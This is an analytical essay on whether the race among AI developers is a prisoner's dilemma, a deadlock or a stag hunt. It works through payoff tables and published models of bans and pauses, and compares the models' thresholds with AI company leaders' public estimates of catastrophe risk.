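# The deadlock objection to prisoner's dilemma accounts of the AI race

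## How does a deadlock differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable AI systems first. Many writers explain it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party follows its own interest and all end up with a result they dislike. On this account, every developer would rather that all held back, but none dares to hold back alone. According to the deadlock objection, however, some developers would reject joint restraint even if every rival were certain to comply, because they judge the danger small or value speed or victory more than safety. They race because they would rather everyone raced than everyone held back, so an enforced agreement would leave them worse off by their own standards.

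### Two developers, four outcomes

Two AI developers, A and B, which may be companies or states, can each race or hold back. Racing here means developing frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) as fast as possible and accepting less safety work to do so. Each developer attaches a payoff to each of the four possible outcomes, and game theorists label these payoffs with letters. T (temptation) is a developer's payoff from racing while its rival holds back, R (reward) is its payoff from mutual restraint, P (punishment) is its payoff from mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) is its payoff from holding back while its rival races. The labels come from work on the prisoner's dilemma and are slightly loaded, because calling mutual racing a "punishment" assumes that the racers dislike it.

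A prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T, R, P, S. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and A's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

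Deadlock has the ranking T, P, R, S. Only the two middle outcomes have swapped places:

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is again A's better choice whatever B does, since it gets A 3 instead of 1 if B holds back and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Both developers therefore race, as before, but each now gets 2, one point more than under mutual restraint. *Other Dilemmas*, a Stanford teaching page, gives the same deadlock payoffs and the example of two countries that fail to reach an arms control agreement because neither wants to disarm.

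An observer who sees A and B racing therefore cannot tell which table describes them. The tables differ only in how R compares with P, and neither developer can choose between those two outcomes alone, because each also depends on what the rival does.

The third game, the stag hunt, has the ranking R, T, P, S. Each developer likes mutual restraint best and holds back if it is sure that the other will. It races only when it doubts the other, so the main thing the two sides lack is assurance.

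In all three games, T is higher than P and P is higher than S. The games differ in the rank of R, which is third in a deadlock, second in a prisoner's dilemma, and first in a stag hunt. The two developers can also rank R differently. In a one-sided deadlock, one developer prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing and the other prefers mutual racing.

A laboratory experiment shows how little players' behaviour may reveal about where R, the payoff when both play safe, ranks among the four payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 participants, in pairs, chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development over at least five rounds. Unsafe play paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps along the track instead of one. It also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback,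 up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers point out that the payoffs within a single round, T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, form a deadlock.

Over the whole game, the setback risk changes the ranking of outcomes. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the setback, so mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the maximum risk passes about 13%. A player who always chooses Unsafe against an always-Safe opponent can expect 121.6 points, multiplied by the same chance. For players restricted to these two fixed strategies, the 10% version is still a deadlock, since mutual Unsafe play brings about 61 points each, against 59 for mutual safety. The 60% and 90% versions are stag hunts. At 60%, mutual Unsafe play brings about 27 points each and a lone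 Unsafe player gets about 49, both less than the 59 from mutual safety.

Participants nonetheless chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two. The opponent's last move predicted their choices far better than the level of risk did. The experiment is a loose analogy for AI, since the setback hit only the player who took the risks, and real participants could switch strategy from round to round. But the share of unsafe choices gave very little evidence of which game the participants were playing.

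### The dilemma account and the objection to it

The case for the prisoner's dilemma starts with a single company. If it pauses while the rest continue, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues, it could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer; the same holds among countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put this reasoning into a table for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They present this as the view of people who favour racing, then attack it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the account a full mathematical model. The account appeals partly because it explains how people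 who sincerely warn of catastrophe can keep building the technology, without implying that they are liars or fools. It also suggests a remedy, because developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome an agreement that binds all of them. The label is now close to a default, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to study AI safety risks, lists capability races as its example of a prisoner's dilemma.

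Most of this is also true of a developer in deadlock. Such a developer dreads holding back alone, since S is the worst payoff in both games, and it speeds up when a rival does. Evidence that developers fear one another therefore cannot establish a prisoner's dilemma. The account also requires that each developer prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and people often assume that any sensible person must have this preference.

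A developer may put the catastrophe probability (its own estimate of the chance that advanced AI ends in disaster for everyone) very low. For such a developer, mutual restraint adds little safety and postpones any benefits of the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the pro-racing argument that if well-behaved AGI would cure diseases and speed up growth, then, other things equal, it is better to have it sooner. They also report a stronger argument, which can persuade even people who take the danger seriously. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend, may depend on having more capable systems to study and to use as researchers. If so, slowing down would also slow the safety work, and restraint would reduce the risk by less than it seems.

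A developer that accepts both arguments could be offered a treaty with perfect verification, believe that every rival would comply, and still refuse to sign. It would be wrong to call this developer trapped, because it prefers racing to mutual restraint. Verification solves the problem of developers that want restraint but distrust each other, so it would not change this developer's decision.

The objection can hold even if the developer is wrong about the risk. A deadlock between developers also does not mean that racing is good for anybody else, because the table includes only the two players' payoffs and leaves out the public, which would share in any catastrophe.

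Other critics move R in the opposite direction. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and that cooperation is therefore preferable for the states involved. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion for developers who think catastrophe likely enough. It leaves the variants that produce deadlock to its footnotes as not very interesting, though the deadlock objection is entirely about those variants. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) called it an open question whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem at all, and that still seems the right starting point.

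### A warning from international relations

Scholars of arms races and trade wars met this problem decades before AI developers did. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) asks how states can realise common interests without a central authority above them. For a mutual benefit to exist, he writes, the parties must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection ("defection" is the general term for what is here called racing). If even one of them prefers mutual defection, coordination cannot make both better off, and the word cooperation is "devoid of meaning". His examples are two superpowers that would both rather race than accept arms control, and a believer in economic self-sufficiency who is asked to open the borders.

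One party's opposition to mutual restraint is enough to create a deadlock. In a one-sided deadlock, one developer wants restraint and its rival does not, so more trust between them would not give them a common interest in the proposed measure.

Oye advised analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest, just as medical students learn to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. He observed that analysts seldom do this because game theorists had paid little attention to deadlock, whose outcome follows directly from the payoffs, while the prisoner's dilemma offers a puzzle. Because the literature concentrates on puzzles, it can give readers the impression that most conflicts are puzzling.

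Oye credits the warning to the political scientist Harrison Wagner. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that other scholars had used them to explain. Those scholars had attributed much international conflict to the absence of world government rather than to the aggressive intentions of particular governments. The prisoner's dilemma account of AI similarly blames the structure of the race rather than the wishes of the racers.

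Still, Oye's advice is only about which hypothesis to consider first. It isn't evidence that deadlock is common among states or AI developers, and whether deadlock is the more likely explanation in this case depends on what developers want. Oye also didn't treat preferences as fixed. He discussed changing them by linking one issue to another and by teaching a rival about cause and effect.

The two games also differ in practice when they are repeated. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat to answer defection with defection can keep both sides cooperating, because each would lose the gains of cooperation. In a deadlock, the same threat doesn't deter the rival, because it already prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

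### Restraint from what?

Both tables show "holding back" as a single option, but real proposals range from shared safety tests to slower development to a full pause. A developer's ranking of the outcomes can differ across these three, so they need to be considered separately.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, falls under shared tests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the accord and finds that its audits can lower risk but will not slow the race, because each lab remains free to set its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. In the paper's calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and a common rule would extend that to 69 months. A full pause would go further, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)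 considers whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A developer can be in different games at once, as some invented numbers show. Suppose it values mutual racing at 10. It values testing by everyone at 12, because shared tests take a little time but remove some risk it worries about. It values a full pause at 4, because a pause removes more risk but postpones everything it hopes to gain. Suppose also that, for either measure, it does best by racing while its rival complies and worst by complying while its rival races. If the rival has the same preferences, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma over tests and in deadlock over a pause. Either could sincerely say "we would accept restraint if everyone did" and then vote against a moratorium. Signing an agreement about audits is therefore weak evidence that a developer wants a slower pace.

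Writers on the AI race sometimes mean different things by cooperation. In the LessWrong post, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues, both countries can hold back and AGI still arrives by a more careful route. A developer could easily prefer the careful route to racing, but prefer racing to never building. Two authors could then correctly disagree about whether that developer is in deadlock, because it would be under the post's definition of cooperation but not under the model's.

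Oye mentions that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what counted as defection from détente. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) divides international cooperation into two linked problems. States first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it, and only the enforcement stage resembles a prisoner's dilemma. A debate about the AI race that starts with enforcement skips the bargaining stage, where developers would have to identify a form of restraint that each prefers to racing.

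## Under what conditions does a developer prefer racing to mutual restraint?

A developer prefers mutual racing when P, its payoff if everyone races, is higher than R, its payoff if everyone holds back. Which is higher depends on how likely and how bad the developer thinks a catastrophe would be, what it expects from winning or losing, how likely it thinks it is to win, and what it would give up by holding back. A small model shows how these estimates combine, with some unexpected results. For example, a greater fear of losing the race makes deadlock less likely.

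### When restraint means never building

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models mutual restraint as a permanent full pause, in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. Each side's payoff is then 0, so every other payoff measures a gain or loss relative to that world. If somebody builds superintelligence, the winner loses control of its system with probability p, the catastrophe probability, and then everyone gets D, a large negative number. If the winner keeps control, it gets W and the loser gets L. A developer is sure to win if it races alone, and wins with probability v if both race.

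The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD
- P = (1 − p)(vW + (1 − v)L) + pD

The term vW + (1 − v)L in the last line is the average prize, M, that a developer can expect from a race that ends safely, before anyone knows who will win.

P exceeds S by (1 − p)v(W − L), which is positive whenever winning is better than losing, the developer has some chance of winning, and catastrophe is not certain. Under these conditions, racing is the better reply to a racing rival however terrible D is, because D has the same weight in both payoffs and cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model, where the winner alone gets a large prize and everybody suffers a catastrophe if it happens, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone.

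That result concerns how a developer responds to its rival. D does not cancel when a developer compares mutual racing with mutual restraint, because under mutual restraint nobody builds the system that could escape control. The cancellation explains why a developer that fears losing control may race anyway, but it doesn't show whether that developer would welcome a ban.

To answer that, we need to know when P is above 0. This happens when p is below M / (M − D), and a developer with so low an estimate prefers mutual racing to a ban. T is above 0 when p is below W / (W − D), and a developer then prefers racing alone to a ban. Suppose that W = 10, L = −4, D = −100 and v = 0.5. The average prize is 3, so the first boundary lies at 3/103, or 2.9%, and the other at 10/110, or 9.1%. The game is a deadlock below 2.9%, a prisoner's dilemma between 2.9% and 9.1%, and a stag hunt above that. One value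 of p from each range gives these payoffs, rounded to one decimal place:

| Catastrophe probability | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 0 | 0.9 | −5.9 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0 | −2.2 | −8.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −6.5 | 0 | −12.5 | −18.4 | Stag hunt |

These thresholds depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe is compared with the prize. If D is −1,000, deadlock ends at 0.3% and the prisoner's dilemma at 1%. If D is −20, they end at 13% and 33%. Two developers with the same estimate of the risk can therefore be in different games if one minds catastrophe more or wants victory more.

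The post is mainly about the upper boundary. It responds to Hunter Ash, a sceptic of AI treaties, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. In the model, an agreement needs a risk that high to sustain itself only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Above these levels, each side would keep to a ban if it was sure the other would. This is a good reply to Ash, but it doesn't settle what happens at lower estimates of the risk, where one developer may want a ban that needs enforcing and another may not want a ban at all.

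The model also uses the same p whether one developer races or two do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk, because speed leaves less room for caution and gives society less time to adapt. If so, mutual racing is worse than the formula implies, and the deadlock range shrinks. In the comments, the post's author considers a related change to the model, in which the losing developer's misaligned system can still cause a catastrophe after the race is over. If each of the two systems independently goes wrong with probability p, and either failure is fatal, the danger from mutual racing is nearly twice p, and the upper limit of deadlock in the example falls from 2.9% to about 1.5%.

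### Losing, and the chance of winning

If L is −10 instead of −4, losing is as bad as winning is good. With even odds, the average prize is zero and P is −100p. Any catastrophe probability above zero then makes mutual racing worse than a ban, so the deadlock range disappears.

The post's main model assumes that each side would use its superintelligence to take something from the other, so the winner gains what the loser loses, and that each side has an even chance of winning. The author puts the alternatives in footnotes and explains in the comments that dropping the assumption about what the loser loses does not move the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. This is correct because W / (W − D) contains neither L nor v, so the assumption is a sensible simplification when asking whether a ban could hold without enforcement.

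How bad losing would be is debatable. A commenter on the post pointed out that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the loser and might share many of its values, and the author agreed. This seems plausible for two companies in the same country, and it puts L closer to zero than to −W. L could even be positive if the loser also benefits from the cures and growth that the winner's system brings. With L = 4 and the other numbers unchanged, a developer prefers mutual racing to a ban whenever p is below 6.5%. Below about 3.8%, it would even rather let its rival build superintelligence alone than have nobody build it. The ranking is then T, P, S, R, which is not strictly a deadlock, but the developer has even less reason to sign a ban.

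Fear of the rival, by contrast, makes a state more likely to prefer mutual restraint. If a state regards defeat as a disaster and sets L at −20, the average prize at even odds is −5, and it prefers a ban to mutual racing at every catastrophe probability. It also has more reason to avoid holding back alone, since S has fallen too. The danger of a rival's victory, which people often give as the reason a country cannot stop, is in this model a good reason not to stop alone, but it is an equally good reason to want both sides to stop. A government moved mainly by fear of defeat is therefore more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma than in a deadlock.

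A developer's confidence that it will win can offset its fear of losing. The average prize is positive when v is above −L / (W − L), which means above 50% if L = −10 and above 67% if L = −20. Suppose L is −10 and each developer believes that its own chance of winning is 80%. Each then expects an average prize of 6, and deadlock returns for both at catastrophe probabilities up to 5.7%.

The developers cannot both be right about their chances of winning, since their true chances add up to no more than 100%. If the probability of catastrophe is 3%, each developer expects about 2.8 from mutual racing and 0 from a ban, so each would refuse the ban. But if the true odds are even, the expected payoff from racing is −3 for each. They are in deadlock by their own estimates, yet both would do better with the ban. Evidence about the danger of AI might not change their minds, because they may already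 estimate the danger correctly and be mistaken about their chances of winning.

If the developers' estimates of their own chances are accurate, their two average prizes add up to W + L. Both prizes can be positive only if this sum is positive, meaning that a race that ends safely gives the winner more than it takes from the loser. If the winner's gain equals the loser's loss, only the side with the better chance can prefer racing. A footnote in the post mentions this possibility, that the game can be a deadlock for the favourite but not for its rival.

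*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that two states both know the gap in capability between them. The paper leaves uncertainty about the gap to later work, but conjectures that more uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more cases. That would make sense if uncertainty moved each side's estimate of its chance of winning towards 50%. However, uncertainty also allows wishful thinking, and two states that cannot see each other's progress may each conclude that they are ahead.

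### When restraint only postpones AI

A permanent ban is the most extreme form of restraint. Under a slower pace or a temporary pause, advanced AI still arrives, but later and perhaps more safely. A developer then has to compare the arrival date and level of risk under racing with those under restraint.

Let the stakes be the difference in value between a safe arrival and a catastrophe. Racing gives the developer the value of a safe arrival, minus the stakes multiplied by the catastrophe probability under racing. Restraint gives it the same value, minus the cost of delay, minus the stakes multiplied by the lower catastrophe probability under restraint. The value of a safe arrival appears on both sides and drops out, so the developer prefers mutual racing when:

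cost of delay > (catastrophe probability if all race − catastrophe probability if all hold back) × stakes

The bracketed term is the amount by which restraint reduces risk. The game is a deadlock if the inequality holds for both developers, provided that each still ranks racing alone as the best outcome and holding back alone as the worst.

Suppose the stakes are 100 and the loss from delay is 3. If restraint cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, it reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 2, which is less than the loss from delay, so the developer prefers to race. If restraint cuts the probability from 10% to 4%, the reduction is 6, and the developer prefers restraint. The developer prefers to race whenever restraint cuts the probability by less than three percentage points, regardless of the starting probability. It would therefore also race if it expected a 50% chance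 of catastrophe under racing and 48% under restraint.

A high estimate of risk therefore does not rule out deadlock, because a developer may believe that a pause would do little to reduce the risk. It did rule out deadlock in the model of a permanent ban, where, with the original numbers, nobody who put the probability of catastrophe above 2.9% preferred mutual racing. The same formula gives that result. A permanent ban removes the whole risk, so the risk reduction equals p, and it forgoes the entire average prize of 3. The stakes are the difference between 3 and −100, or 103, so racing is better when 3 is greater than 103p, which means when p is below about 2.9%.

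This also means that a developer's public estimate of the probability of catastrophe is, by itself, weak evidence about its preference, which also depends on what it expects to happen during the pause. It should want a two-year pause if it expects safety researchers to solve most of the problem in that time, but it may regard those years as wasted if it expects them to learn little until they have more capable systems to study. The bracket could even be negative for a developer that expected a pause to make matters worse, for instance by handing the lead to a less careful group outside the agreement. Such a developer would reject the pause even if it gave up nothing by waiting.

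The developer's preference also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose it loses 1 for each year of delay, with the stakes still at 100. If the first year of a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 7%, the developer gains 3 in expectation, so it prefers a one-year pause to racing. If a second year lowers the probability only from 7% to 6.5%, that year adds a gain of 0.5, which is less than the loss from waiting. The developer would still accept a two-year pause if the only alternative were racing, since it would gain 3.5 and lose 2 overall, but it would bargain for the shorter one. If further years did not reduce the risk at all, it would prefer racing to any pause of four years or more.

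The analysis so far has assumed that restraint leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. A leader may doubt that, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose W is 10 and L is −4 again, and a leader expects to win 80% of the time if everybody races now but only 60% of the time after a pause. If AI arrives safely, the lost lead reduces the leader's expected payoff by 20% of the difference between W and L, or 2.8. That is almost as much as the loss from delay in the example above, and the leader bears both losses. The follower gains what the leader loses, so it may favor a pause that the leader opposes, even if the two agree completely about the danger.

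### Profit against the risk of disaster

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains a formula very close to the delay formula, in a model of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and in institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with the distance above the threshold. Restraint in this model means that both firms slow down to speed g.

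In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), so they give up (1 − g)(α − β) of growth, which is another form of the cost of delay. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. When the effective hazard is lower than the growth given up, both firms earn more by racing together than by slowing down together. Racing alone is better still, and slowing down alone is worse than slowing down together, so the ranking is T, P, R, S. This is a deadlock, although the paper does not use the word.

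With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's parameters (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, in arbitrary units of time), the boundary below which firms do better by racing together than by keeping pace with safety is a hazard of 0.5. For each unit of a firm's initial profit, keeping pace is worth 0.40, while joint racing is worth about 0.42 at a hazard of 0.4 and about 0.34 at a hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh also find a higher boundary at (1 − g)α, which is 1 here. If the hazard is constant and each firm must choose once between racing forever and keeping pace forever, their formulas give a deadlock below 0.5, a prisoner's dilemma between 0.5 and 1, and a stag hunt above 1. The LessWrong model has the same three ranges in the same order.

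In their model, faster safety progress can move a firm out of deadlock because the firm then gives up less growth by keeping pace with safety. This effect outweighs the opposing one, which is that faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. Patience also helps if the risk rises as the firms move further above the threshold, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers late in the race. A larger β helps too, because joint racing brings in less extra profit when each firm's progress takes more from the other.

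In this model, a disaster costs a firm only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the losses to society.

### Which published models leave room for deadlock?

Several models that seem to show a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt assume from the start that everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the numbers in their matrix are meant only to rank the outcomes as the pro-racing view does. Other models derive the payoffs from more basic assumptions, and readers have to follow the derivation to see whether deadlock is still possible.

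Abraham and colleagues at RAND start with a game that two countries play once. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline route or an accelerated route that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that arrives first gets A and the other gets B, both positive. If the countries choose the same route, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x, which is less than a half. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both also bear a shared loss c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

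Mutual restraint (R) gives each country the average of A and B, and mutual racing (P) gives each the same average minus c. The model requires c to be positive, so R is always higher than P and deadlock cannot occur. Which game the countries face then depends on whether one gains by accelerating alone, which it does when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, that expression equals 1.2. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 7.2, R = 7, P = 6 and S = 4.8. If c is 2, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

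Their appendix considers a negative c, under which mutual acceleration would be better for both countries, but dismisses it as implausible because it would mean that unaligned or uncontrolled AGI was good for everyone. But deadlock can also arise when c is positive. Suppose c stays at 1, but AGI arrives later when both countries take the baseline route, and each loses 1.5 from the wait. R then falls from 7 to 5.5 while P stays at 6, which makes the game a deadlock. Each country only has to believe that the delay would be worse than the added danger, not that uncontrolled AGI is good. The original game cannot represent this belief because it does not include the timing of AGI's arrival.

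A repeated version of the game does include time. In each round, AGI has a fixed chance of not arriving, in which case the countries collect interim returns from less advanced AI. (Abraham and colleagues call this chance p, but it is unrelated to the probability of catastrophe.) The chance is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, so acceleration affects who gets AGI and how dangerous it is, but not how soon it arrives. This is odd for a model of a race, and it means the model again leaves out any loss from delaying AGI itself.

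Interim returns can still bring deadlock back. If the chance that AGI does not arrive is 90% per round, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before it does. With c = 1, both countries then prefer mutual acceleration to mutual restraint if it earns each of them more than about 0.11 extra per round. They are in deadlock if accelerating is also the better reply to either choice by the rival and holding back alone is the worst outcome. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on the opposite case, in which the baseline route earns more and cooperation can last. For companies that earn their revenue from the newest models, the assumption that acceleration earns more is at least as natural.

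They also assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same benefits and risks. This rules out cases where one country sees a prisoner's dilemma and the other a deadlock, and cases where both are overconfident. They list differing perceptions, unequal payoffs and the possibility that AGI never arrives as extensions for future work. Their main policy conclusion depends on these simplifications. They write that two countries are locked in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. This is true in their model, but if the losses from delay are large enough, the same judgement puts the countries in a deadlock.

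The moratorium paper reaches more hopeful conclusions, but its assumptions also rule out deadlock. In its model, each of two states either races or pauses, and a pause is a temporary halt that makes superintelligence safe. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that paused has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth less, down to 0 if the winner takes everything. Compared with a mutual race, a mutual pause removes the risk of losing control, leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged and involves no loss of time, so both states prefer it.

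For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. A mutual race is worth 0.275 to each if a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If they object to catastrophe only because it would deprive them of the prize, racing is worth 0.425, still less than a pause.

Whether a state can gain by racing alone depends on the model's conditions. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is at the paper's lower level, the formulas imply that racing is the better reply to a pausing rival until the cost of catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above that, a state pauses if its rival does, which the paper calls the Trust world. Above about 8.9 times, it pauses even if its rival races, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. Under the paper's payoffs, both states prefer a mutual pause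 in every world, including the one where they end up racing, although the paper presents this shared preference as a mark of the Trust world.

In the example where catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, the mutual pause is better by 0.225. If each state thought that the delay would reduce its payoff by a quarter of the value of a safe win, both would prefer to race, and the game would be a deadlock. The result also depends on the 15% risk, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases on surveys of AI researchers and applies to both states, leaving differences in belief about the harm from uncontrolled AI to future work. For a state that put the risk at 1%, the advantage of the mutual pause would shrink to 0.015, and a loss from delay of just 2% of the value of a safe win would make it prefer the race.

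## Do developers who think catastrophe unlikely prefer to race?

A developer with a low enough estimate of the catastrophe probability will usually prefer racing to a long pause, because even a pause that eliminated the risk would bring it little benefit. In the delay example, where the stakes are 100 and the loss from waiting is 3, a developer that puts the probability at 2% races because it can gain at most 2 from restraint. It might still accept a less burdensome measure, such as shared safety tests.

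Low estimates can therefore produce a deadlock over a pause. Whether they do in practice depends on what the leaders of the main developers believe, and those who have given estimates have given high ones.

### What the heads of the developers have said

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk of xAI put the chance of annihilation at 20% on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised putting a number on the risk of catastrophe. Altman has said that the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that it was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

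Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has come closest to dismissing the danger. In 2017 he called talk of doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". But in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", though he didn't say how serious he thought they were.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Musk and Zuckerberg did not. Musk's estimate of the risk is among the highest, so a missing signature is poor evidence that someone thinks the risk is small. A signature is also poor evidence of wanting to slow down, because the statement didn't mention the pace of development.

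Developers have sounded more worried in their most recent statements. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and Altman agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reported in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that Anthropic plans to warn investors, before it sells shares to the public, that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such an early date an outlier even among people who work on AI safety.

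There is much less evidence about China. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but his remark does not show how the people who run DeepSeek or Alibaba rank the four outcomes.

### How the numbers compare with the thresholds

In the worked example of a permanent ban, the game is a deadlock when the probability of catastrophe is below 2.9%, a prisoner's dilemma between 2.9% and 9.1%, and a stag hunt above 9.1%. Amodei's and Musk's estimates are well above 9.1%, so the model would put them in a stag hunt. "Not zero" is consistent with all three games. The LessWrong post that supplied the model concludes from statements like these that most of the people in charge take the danger seriously enough that, by their own judgment, an agreement should be possible.

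That conclusion depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the prize, which they have not said. With the example's prizes and even odds of winning, someone who puts the risk at 10% prefers mutual racing to a ban only if catastrophe is less than 2.7 times as bad as winning is good. At 25%, catastrophe would have to be at least slightly less bad than winning is good. These would be strange values for anyone who takes extinction seriously. Confidence in winning helps explain how a worried developer could still prefer to race. For a developer that expects to win 80% of the time, the limits rise to about 6.5 times at 10% risk and 2.2 times at 25%. Even so, company heads who sincerely hold double-digit estimates are unlikely to be in deadlock over a permanent ban unless they care enormously about winning.

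Whether a temporary pause is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk it would remove. If the stakes are 100 and pausing loses 3, a pause must remove 30% of the risk to be worthwhile for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and 12% of it for someone who puts it at 25%. The heads of the developers seldom say how much they think a pause would remove. Marcus Williams, a researcher at OpenAI, came closer than most. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that he put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But that figure covers only the case without restraint, so it does not show how much he thinks a slowdown would help.

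The estimates also refer to different events. Things going "really, really badly" could include outcomes short of extinction, whereas *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The speakers also have interests of their own. A company head may exaggerate the danger to make the product seem powerful, or play it down to reassure customers and regulators. Nobody can tell from a single public estimate which pressure was stronger.

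### Three reasons to expect little from a pause

People may doubt the case for restraint because they think that the risk is small, that it is real but restraint would not reduce it, or that it is real but far off. These doubts often sound alike, but only the first requires believing that catastrophe is unlikely.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the risk of catastrophe is small. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says the arguments for it "don't really hold water" and are science fiction, which laboratories find tempting because it helps them recruit. Laboratories may have that motive, but it doesn't tell us whether the arguments are wrong. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects more specifically in Scientific American's *AI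 Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that surveys invite speculation about extinction without specifying the mechanism that would cause it. A developer who agrees with either man would expect a pause to prevent almost nothing.

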